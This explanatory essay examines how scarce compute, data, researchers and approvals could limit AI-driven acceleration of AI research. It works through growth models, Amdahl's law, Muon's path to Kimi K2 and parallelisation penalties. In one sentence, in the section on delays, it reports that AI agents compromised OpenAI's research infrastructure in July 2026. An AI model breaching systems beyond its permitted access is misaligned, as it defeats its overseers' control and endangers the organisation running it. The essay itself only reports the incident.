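# Organisational, compute and data-access bottlenecks as limits on the speed of AI progress

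## How AI progress is made and what can hold it back

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from better methods, more computing hardware, and more or better data. A better method makes an AI system more capable only after developers have tested it on small models and then larger ones, built it into the training of a full-size model, and refined and released that model. Each step depends on skilled people, time on specialised chips, data, or permission to proceed, all of which are scarce. A bottleneck is a slow-growing input or a slow step that limits the whole process, however fast the other parts become.

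Bottlenecks matter to forecasts of AI progress because AI systems now do part of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI speeds up research, and research produces better AI, each advance could speed up the next.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that the explosion may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find or the loop of machines improving machines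 may stall for lack of some input.

### From an idea to a released model

The history of the optimiser Muon illustrates the steps. A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs text through the network in small units, called tokens, and corrects the parameters after each batch. The optimiser is the rule for making these corrections. AdamW was the default for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Muon orthogonalises the running average of recent corrections, which roughly means evening it out so that a few directions do not dominate.

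Proposing such an idea takes people but very little computation. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) compares the optimiser with its rivals on a model with 124 million parameters and reports that it improves sample efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) by over 30%. The first trillion-parameter model to use Muon was more than 8,000 times larger than this test model.

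Researchers put new ideas through a series of tests, and the computation these tests need is called experiment compute. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how Hugging Face built a model of 3 billion parameters. The team's standard small test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight chips. In the team's experience, a change that hurts a small model is safe to discard, but one that helps still needs a longer test on something closer to the final model.

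*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes larger tests of Muon that confirmed this. The team had already found Muon clearly better than AdamW on Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters. But at 53 billion parameters, the attention logits, which are the scores that determine how strongly one token influences another, quickly passed 1,000. Scores that high usually make training unstable and can ruin a run. One known remedy capped the scores only after the numbers used to compute them had grown, and another did not work with the team's chosen form of attention.

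So the team wrote a new remedy, QK-Clip. After each update, it compares the largest score *S* in each part of the attention mechanism with a threshold *τ*, which the team set at 100. If *S* is higher, QK-Clip shrinks the two sets of weights that produce the score, in the simplest case by multiplying each by the square root of *τ*/*S*. If the score is 400, *τ*/*S* is one quarter, so both sets are halved and the score falls to 100. The team then had to run experiments to check that the clipping did not make the model learn worse. At this stage the scarce inputs were compute for experiments and engineers who understood both the optimiser and the architecture.

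The main training run comes next, and it needs a lot of data and training compute (the computation spent on the model to be used or released). Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens with no sudden jumps in its error. High-quality human text is running short, which is partly why the team cared about Muon's efficiency. It is also why they had a language model rewrite some of the training texts. In one comparison, ten passes over the original texts gave 23.8% accuracy on a test of factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%.

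In the main run, a new method also has to work alongside everything else that has changed since the last model. *No Second Run* (2026), by SII and Xinxu AI, documents this integration work for a 30-billion-parameter model that a newly formed team trained in three months. The data passed through six pipelines with more than 30 processing stages, and the training software went through more than 130 versions. Separate teams handled data, infrastructure, training and evaluation, and the hardest problems involved more than one team's area. For example, an infrastructure change interacted with the optimiser's settings and caused an anomaly in the training metrics.

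A full-length run of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of chip-hours, and most projects can afford only one, so most hypotheses never get an end-to-end test. The developers stopped one pilot run at 1 trillion tokens and another at 3 trillion, and used them to find faults before the main run of 11.8 trillion. At the 1-trillion mark, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 in the initial pilot, 52.0 in the revised one and 56.8 in the main run. Data and settings changed together, so the nine-point gain can't be attributed to any single change.

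After the main training run, developers tune the model. Kimi K2's developers generated demonstrations of software tools in use, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Tuning requires suitable tasks, reliable ways to score them, and computation to run the model as it produces its attempts.

The last input is approval. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The Muon optimiser went from publication to use in a released trillion-parameter model in well under two years. That model was Moonshot's Kimi K2, released openly in July 2025, and GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 later used Muon too. But Muon is one successful idea, and its history doesn't show how many others failed or were never tested at large scale.

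### Effective compute and the three uses of compute

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, as measured by tests or by use. Halving the compute required therefore doubles efficiency. As a simple illustration, they say the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which works out at a factor of about 2.5 a year.

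Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab trains its models with 100 units of compute, then adopts an optimiser that reaches the same result with half the computation, roughly the gain *The Hitchhiker's Guide* reports for Muon. Its 100 physical units now provide 200 units of effective compute. If the lab also triples its chips, it has 300 physical units and 600 units of effective compute.

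The multiplication is a simplification, because some methods bring larger gains at larger scales. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites experiments that compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> calculations of training compute, and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that amount. When gains grow with scale like this, a lab with a fixed stock of chips cannot get the larger ones, and some apparent progress in software is the result of buying hardware.

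Experiments take a large share of the chips. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. For the much smaller Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the estimates are 22.6% and 12.3%, over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, final runs may account for a larger share of actual computation than of spending.

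In Hugging Face's project, by contrast, the main run took 276,480 chip-hours, and tests and debugging took 161,280, or 37% of the total. These figures cover one small model built on a familiar design, whereas a company's whole research budget also includes work on ideas that fail.

The third use of compute is inference, which means running finished models for customers or for research. It grows in importance as AI systems do more of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the compute of one frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models) could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. But the lab would have to divide its chips between running these artificial researchers and running their experiments.

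### Amdahl's law

AI speeds up some parts of research far more than others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a frontier lab into more than sixty tasks in six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Faster coding helps mainly with building, so its effect on the overall speed of research depends on how much time the other phases take.

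Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. It bears the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer architect who made the underlying argument about parallel computers in 1967. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part that gets faster, and let *s* be the factor by which that part speeds up. Then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) can do 80 days of a 100-day project ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days don't change, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If the agents did their part a hundred times faster, the project would take 20.8 days, a speed-up of 4.8 times. Even if they did it instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project can never be more than 5 times faster.

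The slow part also takes up a larger share of the time, rising from 20% at the start to 71% in the 28-day project. OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate in its own research will likewise take up more of the researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that compute may become one as well.

The limit of 5 assumes that the job is fixed, that its steps happen one after another, and that the slow part never gets faster. These assumptions may not hold in real research. If agents learn to do some of the remaining work, *p* rises, and at 95% the limit is 20. Agents might also design experiments that need less waiting. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that more research could make small experiments better guides to what works at large scale. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks is about which tasks will stay in the slow part, and for how long.

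### Delays, slower progress and ceilings

People use the word "bottleneck" for three different effects. One is a fixed delay, which moves progress to a later date without changing its pace. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Such a pause happens once and may not even leave chips idle. When the company put new restrictions on one class of models in August, researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall in use in the workloads OpenAI analysed.

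The loss from a lower rate of progress grows every year. A lab that can test only half of its promising ideas will probably improve its models more slowly for as long as that limit lasts. Its progress can still accelerate, but from a lower rate.

Amdahl's law describes a ceiling on acceleration. Progress may speed up a great deal at first, but past a certain point, further improvement in the fast steps adds almost nothing. Evidence that some step is slow or expensive does not show whether progress can keep accelerating, because only this ceiling bears directly on that question.

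The effect of a slow step depends on whether other work can continue during it. Some training runs currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If researchers prepare the next model while the current one trains, a three-month run delays each model by three months but need not lengthen the interval between models. If instead each generation of AI has to design its successor, the next run cannot start until the current one finishes, so three-month runs allow at most four generations a year, however capable the designers are.

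Developers might avoid that limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, or by finding methods that need less training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities and say nobody knows how far either can go.

### Gradual and explosive progress

Gradual progress means that AI capabilities keep improving at about the pace of recent years, or speed up only slowly. Gradual progress can still be fast, and Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady". They contrast it with an intelligence explosion, in which AI accelerates its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. They focus on a software-driven explosion, which would come from AI improving AI software without more hardware.

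Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the much stronger case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. Ordinary exponential growth never does this, because a quantity that doubles every year is still finite at every date. But if the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take two years in total. For less extreme cases they use "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without growth in any outside input, such as human labour or training compute.

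Whether bottlenecks rule out an explosion depends on how it is defined. If AI progress became ten times faster and stayed at that pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. That is an explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by Cunningham and colleagues'. Any firm ceiling on the pace of progress rules out infinite capability in finite time, but the fivefold ceiling from the worked example would still allow two years of advances in under five months. Anyone arguing that progress will be gradual therefore has to show that the ceiling is low or that the pace will take a long time to approach it.

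## Growth models: when a scarce input limits an acceleration

Economists study such ceilings with models of how research produces ideas. Many of the models they apply to AI build on one that Charles Jones published in 1995, in which each new idea can make the next one harder to find. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adapts this approach to a company that needs both researchers and compute for experiments.

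### The research equation

Whitfill and Wu write the improvement of algorithms as

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *A*<sup>*φ*</sup> × *F*<sup>*λ*</sup>

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises. *F* is research effort, and *θ* is a constant that sets how productive this effort is overall.

The exponent *φ* describes how past progress affects new progress. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *A*<sup>*φ*−1</sup>. If *φ* is 0, the growth rate for a team of constant strength halves whenever efficiency doubles. If *φ* is 1, past progress leaves the growth rate unchanged, and if *φ* is above 1, past progress raises the growth rate. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, is the parallelisation penalty. If *λ* is 0.5, quadrupling the effort at a given time only doubles the pace.

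Research effort combines experiment compute, *K*, with research labour, *L*:

*F* = [*γK*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> + (1−*γ*)*L*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup>]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It is a kind of average in which *γ* is the weight on compute, and doubling both inputs doubles the result. The number *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by about *σ*%. When *σ* is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *K*<sup>*γ*</sup>*L*<sup>1−*γ*</sup>.

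The value of *σ* depends on how far thinking can replace testing. More labour could go into designing experiments carefully and choosing the most promising ones, as Whitfill and Wu point out, but ideas may still need a compute-intensive test in the end. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* (2025) compares innovation to exploring a landscape. AI could help a great deal if the landscape has some hidden structure, but not if the quality of every idea is an independent random draw, because then only a test can show which ideas work. The history of Muon suggests that the landscape is partly structured, since a small test correctly pointed to a gain but the runaway attention scores appeared only in a much larger model.

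The next step is to let AI supply the labour. Suppose an AI system can do everything a human AI researcher does, and running one copy takes *c* units of compute. A lab with *H* human researchers and *K*<sub>inf</sub> units of inference compute then has

*L* = *H* + *A* × *K*<sub>inf</sub>/*c*

Doubling *A* doubles the number of copies that the lab can run on the same chips, but does not make each copy more intelligent. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, therefore calls the result a "labour explosion". Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

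### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu hold human staff and all physical compute fixed, so only *A* changes. As *A* rises, AI copies come to far outnumber people, and *L* grows in proportion to *A*.

If *σ* is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and therefore to *A*. Replacing *F* with *A* in the research equation makes the improvement proportional to *A*<sup>*φ*+*λ*</sup>, so each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>1−*φ*−*λ*</sup> times as long as the one before. With *φ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. With *φ* = 0.3 and the same *λ*, each doubling takes about 7% longer, and progress slows. The condition for an explosion is therefore *φ* + *λ* > 1.

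When *φ* is below 1, this is the same as *r* > 1, where *r* = *λ*/(1−*φ*) is the returns to research effort. If research effort rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by *λ*%. If efficiency rises by 1%, the growth rate falls by (1−*φ*)% because ideas get harder to find. In the two examples, *r* is 1.2 and 0.86.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers infer *r* by comparing past growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the research inputs that produced it. If inputs doubled every year while efficiency quadrupled, *r* would be 2. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses such a comparison to argue that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows, which would put *r* above 1.

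If *σ* is exactly 1, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only (1−*γ*)%, and the condition for an explosion becomes *φ* + (1−*γ*)*λ* > 1. With equal weights on compute and labour (*γ* = 0.5), *φ* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6 give 0.8, so progress slows down, whereas the same values led to an explosion when compute and labour were substitutes.

If *σ* is below 1, fixed compute caps *F*, however many AI researchers the lab runs. Once *F* is close to that cap, growth can speed up only if *φ* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider a *φ* above 1 fairly implausible, because it would let a constant number of human researchers set off an explosion without AI. In their model, an explosion driven by software alone is therefore plausible if compute and labour are substitutes, but not if they are complements.

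### How high the ceiling is

If compute and labour are complements, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on the speed-up that extra labour can produce. Suppose the two have equal weights in a CES function and each is measured relative to its present level. If compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit, research effort approaches 2<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup> times its present level, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution. At *σ* ≈ 0.83 the exponent is 5 and the ceiling is 32 times present effort. At *σ* ≈ 0.71 the exponent is 2.5 and the ceiling is about 5.7 times present effort.

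The formula also gives the path to the ceiling:

| Research labour multiplied by | Research effort at *σ* ≈ 0.71 | at *σ* ≈ 0.83 | at *σ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

If *λ* is 1, the initial pace of progress rises by the same multiples. If *λ* is 0.5, it rises only by their square roots, so the 32-fold ceiling on effort limits the speed-up to 5.7 times.

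The speed-up also fades if ideas get harder to find. Suppose *φ* is 0, *λ* is 1, and unlimited AI labour raises the growth rate 5.7-fold overnight. The growth rate then falls in inverse proportion to efficiency, so it is back at its old value once efficiency has risen 5.7-fold. If *φ* is 0.5, efficiency must rise 32-fold before the growth rate returns to its old value.

The value near 0.7 comes from outside AI. In a post on the possibility of a software-driven explosion, Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research, but argued that complementary inputs are common elsewhere in the economy and that this should inform expectations about AI. As an example, it cited a 2014 paper by Oberfield and Raval, which estimated a value of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI concluded that at this value an acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.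 The 5.7-fold result above shows one way to reach a figure of that size.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which quotes the post, calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to a software-driven explosion. It rejects the manufacturing figure, partly because the data behind such estimates often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital. In the table, doubling labour raises research effort by 38% at *σ* ≈ 0.71 and by 41% at *σ* = 1. Messy economic data can hardly distinguish these two figures, but as labour keeps growing, research effort levels off at 5.7 times its starting level in the first case and rises without limit in the second.

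Another reason is that the manufacturing estimates describe the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers might also become smarter and think faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee. These are only eight guesses about a situation nobody has observed, but a count of workers clearly leaves out extra skill.

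Forethought also finds the implied ceilings unrealistically low. A lab with abundant AI labour could optimise every piece of its software, run smaller experiments, design better ones and stop unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent of most of these. Forethought therefore considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, and thinks *σ* is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This argument rests on informal conversations and judgement. A sceptic could instead accept the low ceiling, an option Forethought says is worth exploring.

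It concludes that compute probably won't block an explosion early on but could well do so after efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### What counts as an experiment

Better algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Forethought argues that this undermines the whole objection, because the input assumed to be fixed can grow.

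In the CES function, if *A* multiplies both the number of experiments and the number of AI researchers, it multiplies *F* by the same factor, because doubling both inputs doubles the result. The condition for an explosion is then *φ* + *λ* > 1 whatever the value of *σ*, so experiments and labour could be strong complements without stopping the acceleration.

The argument works only if experiments at a fixed level of capability remain useful as the best models improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore also consider a version in which research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. They define the number of these experiments as

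*E* = *x* × *K*<sub>res</sub>/*K*<sub>tra</sub>

where *K*<sub>res</sub> is experiment compute and *K*<sub>tra</sub> is training compute. The factor *x* measures how well small experiments predict large ones. If a lab has as much experiment compute as training compute, it can run one full-size experiment. If it can learn the same thing from a run one-thousandth the size, *x* is 1,000 and it can run 1,000 useful experiments.

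Better algorithms do not change *E*, because they raise the effective compute of the experiment and of the full training run by the same factor. With fixed hardware and a fixed *x*, near-frontier experiments are therefore a fixed input, and *σ* below 1 again puts a ceiling on research effort. AI researchers could avoid this ceiling if they kept raising *x* by getting better at learning from small runs.

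Forethought objects that this version predicts a slowdown that has not happened. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments are possible. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed. This evidence is not decisive, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and *x* may also have risen. But if *x* did rise, researchers have already found a way around the bottleneck at least once.

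The choice between the two versions also affects estimates of *σ*. Using company data, Whitfill and Wu find that the inputs are substitutes if the model uses total compute and complements if it uses near-frontier experiments.

### Whether the formula holds over large changes

A separate objection is that the CES function gives absurd answers when applied over many orders of magnitude. For an AI lab with today's researchers but only an abacus for computation, equal starting weights and *σ* ≈ 0.71 imply that unlimited computer chips could make research only 5.7 times faster. Because the function treats its inputs symmetrically, it gives the same limit for unlimited hiring at a lab with one slow researcher and a modern data centre.

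The standard reply is that equal weights describe a particular starting point, where more researchers or more compute would help about equally. Today's labs pay very high salaries for top researchers and also want more chips, so neither input seems to be a hard bottleneck yet. Equal weights would be wrong for the lab with the abacus, where another researcher would add almost nothing.

This reply explains the thought experiments but fits history poorly, because compute has grown far faster than the research workforce. Suppose a lab starts with equal weights on compute and labour at *σ* ≈ 0.71, then increases its compute 100-million-fold and its labour a thousandfold. Under the formula, doubling compute again would raise research effort by only 0.6%. Such a lab would have little reason to buy chips for experiments, yet real labs spend much of their research budgets on them.

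The version with near-frontier experiments avoids this difficulty. As models get larger, a lab has to buy more compute to keep running the same number of large experiments. So continued spending on chips is a reason to doubt the simple formula with raw compute and a low *σ*, but it doesn't rule out a strong bottleneck in large experiments.

Other models do not assume a single fixed *σ*. Forethought cites a hypothesis by Charles Jones that inputs are hard to substitute in the short run but easier in the long run, because companies invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Over long periods the economy looks roughly like the case where *σ* is 1. Adding many AI researchers might then achieve little at first and much more once the lab had reorganised its research around them. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI could complete this reorganisation in days or weeks. That may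 be optimistic, since new ways of doing research also need testing.

Forethought also contrasts "weakest link" with "strongest link" models. The CES function with *σ* below 1 is a weakest-link model, in which one stalled input eventually stalls output. But a lab may have several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, generating better data or improving the software around a finished model. If just one route needs little compute, the lab can concentrate on it, so the compute objection has to hold for every route.

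Cunningham and colleagues are sceptical of any particular formula, because the right one depends on how much intelligence helps research and on how AI systems differ from people. Their approach requires measuring only how much faster algorithms improve when AI becomes slightly more capable. This avoids the dispute over which formula is right, but a measurement taken today can't show whether the effect will persist after a thousandfold increase in AI labour.

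### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

In the models described so far, AI can replace a human researcher completely, and compute is the only scarce input. Other models divide research into tasks, some of which still need people or equipment. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of the subject to a 2017 paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which derived conditions under which automation leads to accelerating or even explosive growth. When tasks are complements, the ones that machines do badly come to limit overall output, so growth can stay steady while automation continues.

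Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to research teams with a fixed budget. The outcome depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the tasks depend on each other. In the central example, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes research output a harmonic mean of task outputs, as in Amdahl's law.

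Suppose machines account for one third of research spending and people for two thirds. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would give a factor of 1.5, because two thirds of the original work remains. The other factor of 1.5 comes from the budget, because the machine tasks now cost nothing and the team can spend all its money on the human tasks, getting 1.5 times as much done there.

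That second factor assumes the team can buy more of the scarce input at the same price. If that input is top researchers or chips that every other lab wants too, the gain would be smaller.

The ceiling is lower still if AI performs only some of the machine tasks and the rest need equipment such as microscopes or particle accelerators. If AI does half of the machine tasks, even infinitely productive AI speeds up research by a factor of only 1.44.

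Taking over human tasks has a much larger effect, because each task AI takes over removes a constraint and frees money for the tasks that remain. If infinitely productive AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the ceiling rises to 4 times the original pace, and at 90% it rises to 225 times. To reach a tenfold speed-up, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it takes over 80% of them, it needs to become only about ten times as productive at its tasks.

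The case for strong bottlenecks rests partly on past experience with computers. Benjamin Jones observes that a computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't progressed at anything like that rate. The example is persuasive about speeding up one task but less informative about AI that can take over most tasks. Jones expects very large gains in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design. AI research involves a lot of software design, but it also depends on experiments.

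These ceilings apply only while the set of tasks that need people stays fixed, and that set may keep shrinking. With the numbers above, halving the share of tasks that need people quadruples the ceiling. If that share halved every year, research might never come close to the ceiling.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of several connected sectors. Research in one sector, such as software, raises the productivity of research in others, while higher economic output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops combined outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

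In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not overturn this result if tasks are automated fast enough. So the fact that AI can't do some tasks today is weak evidence for gradual progress, unless there is also reason to think that AI will take over those tasks slowly. The result depends heavily on the speed of automation, which the simulation can't establish.

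### Where the feedback loop weakens

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same processes as a set of feedback loops. They measure the strength of each link in a loop as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities within each loop, then add the products across loops.

Their basic model has two loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing algorithmic progress makes further improvements easier or harder to find, as *φ* does in the research equation. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress in algorithms keeps accelerating without outside help if

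self-feedback loop + core loop > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly raises the pace of improvement by 0.4%. It also raises capability by 0.5%, and each 1% of capability adds 1% to the pace. This second effect, the core loop, is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Adding the direct effect gives a total of 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so growth slows down. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that 1% more capability added 1.4% to the pace, the core loop would be 0.7 and the total would be 1.1, so growth would accelerate. The group's rough calibration puts the total for current AI below the threshold but rising.

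Scarce inputs weaken the core loop at different points. If AI lacks research taste, a shortage of people who have it limits how much research speeds up as AI improves. Too little experiment compute has the same effect, because ideas wait to be tested. So does too little inference compute, because the lab can't run enough copies of its AI. Shortages of data or training compute weaken the earlier link, from better algorithms to more capable models. However, Cunningham and colleagues note an argument that data may not become a bottleneck if most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

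The total can therefore be above 1 for a while and then fall below it. In the CES function, when AI does nearly all the research labour, the core loop equals *λ* times the percentage by which 1% more labour raises research effort. With equal weights, this percentage starts at 0.5 and falls as labour becomes abundant, if *σ* is below 1. If *φ* = 0.6 and *λ* = 1, the total starts at 1.1. It drops below 1 once AI labour has grown about 7.6-fold at *σ* ≈ 0.83, or only 2.8-fold at *σ* ≈ 0.71. At that point, progress is still faster than before the acceleration began, but its growth rate is falling.

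Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. If training has two processes that need equal amounts of compute, and AI removes almost all the compute needed for one of them, the total only falls by about half. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

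*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives another reason to expect spurts. It compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot takes the apples within its reach, so a second robot of the same height adds little. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a linked post on the same model, says that one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans. On a loose reading of the evidence as of March 2026, agents could advance optimisation problems by about a month of professional effort before they got stuck.

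This challenges the assumption in the research equation that AI copies simply add to the number of researchers. If the apple-picking model is right, running more copies of the same AI soon stops helping, and each new generation of models brings a one-time jump. Whether progress accelerates then depends on how much each generation extends what the agents can do and how quickly the next one arrives.

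Money can relieve some of these shortages. If more capable AI earns more revenue, a company can buy more chips and data, which makes its AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops in their condition, so progress can accelerate even when the core loop is too weak by itself. They expect larger economic loops to work more slowly. AI could also get much better at optimising algorithms without improving similarly at other work, in which case research would accelerate but revenue and the wider economy would not.

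### The time each round takes

In all these equations, improvements feed back into research continuously. In practice, a lab has to design, train and test a better system before that system can contribute to research. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time, and shows that it changes what the explosion conditions mean.

In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*p*</sup>, growth is faster than exponential only if *p* is above 1, and *A* then reaches infinity in finite time. Ord points out that this result depends on the formula. If the rate of improvement is instead proportional to *A* × log *A*, growth is faster than exponential but *A* stays finite at every date. This could happen if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The exception is narrow as long as feedback is continuous.

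When capability grows in separate generations, it normally stays finite at any given date. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can occur before that date, and each adds a finite amount, however large. Capability can become infinite by a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many of them to have a finite total. Times that halve with each generation meet this condition, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

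Whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time depends much less on the size of the improvements than on how the generation time changes. Even a constant improvement per generation is enough if generation times shrink fast enough, while enormous improvements are not enough if the generation time is fixed. AI systems might shorten the generation time by making their successors faster to train, but Ord expects it to reach a practical minimum at some point.

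The result makes explosions in Cunningham and colleagues' sense less likely, and it holds even if compute and labour are perfect substitutes. It is much less reassuring about explosions in Chan and colleagues' broader sense. If each generation takes three months and four successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256, efficiency is 32,768 times higher after a year. At the GPT-2 example's average rate of 2.5-fold a year, the same gain would take more than eleven years.

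## Team organisation: why more researchers or agents bring less than proportional speed

The parallelisation penalty, *λ*, combines several ways that large research teams lose speed. If *λ* is 0.5, a team ten times as large progresses only about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10), so each member contributes about a third as much as before. To progress ten times as fast, the team would need a hundred times as many people.

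Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) applies the penalty to the number of researchers but not to their speed. It sets *λ* at 0.6 and gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. With a fixed stock of chips, 30 times as many researchers make software progress 30<sup>0.3</sup> ≈ 2.8 times faster. If the original researchers think 30 times faster instead, the gain is 30<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 5.5 times. Speed helps more because a fast researcher can learn from each step before taking the next, while 30 researchers who start together can't learn from each other's results.

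The penalty also makes an acceleration build up more slowly. With Forethought's median values, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of software quality takes about 3% less time than the one before. The pace of progress therefore doubles only after 20 doublings in software quality, a millionfold improvement. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed at 1.2, it would double after 12, a 4,000-fold improvement. Most of the early speed-up in this model therefore comes from the initial jump in labour when AI takes over research. Forethought's median estimate is that this jump makes progress 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32 times.

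### Where large teams lose time

Some of the loss comes from duplicated work. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a company that doubles all its inputs can make at least twice as many goods, but a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing. If ten teams each pick at random from ten equally promising ideas, they will cover only 6.5 of them on average, because some teams will pick the same idea. A hundred teams would cover practically all ten, so ten times the effort would yield about 1.5 times as many results. *Academia x Industry* (2026) advises researchers to work out which tools and innovations will appear anyway, to avoid rediscovering them in parallel.

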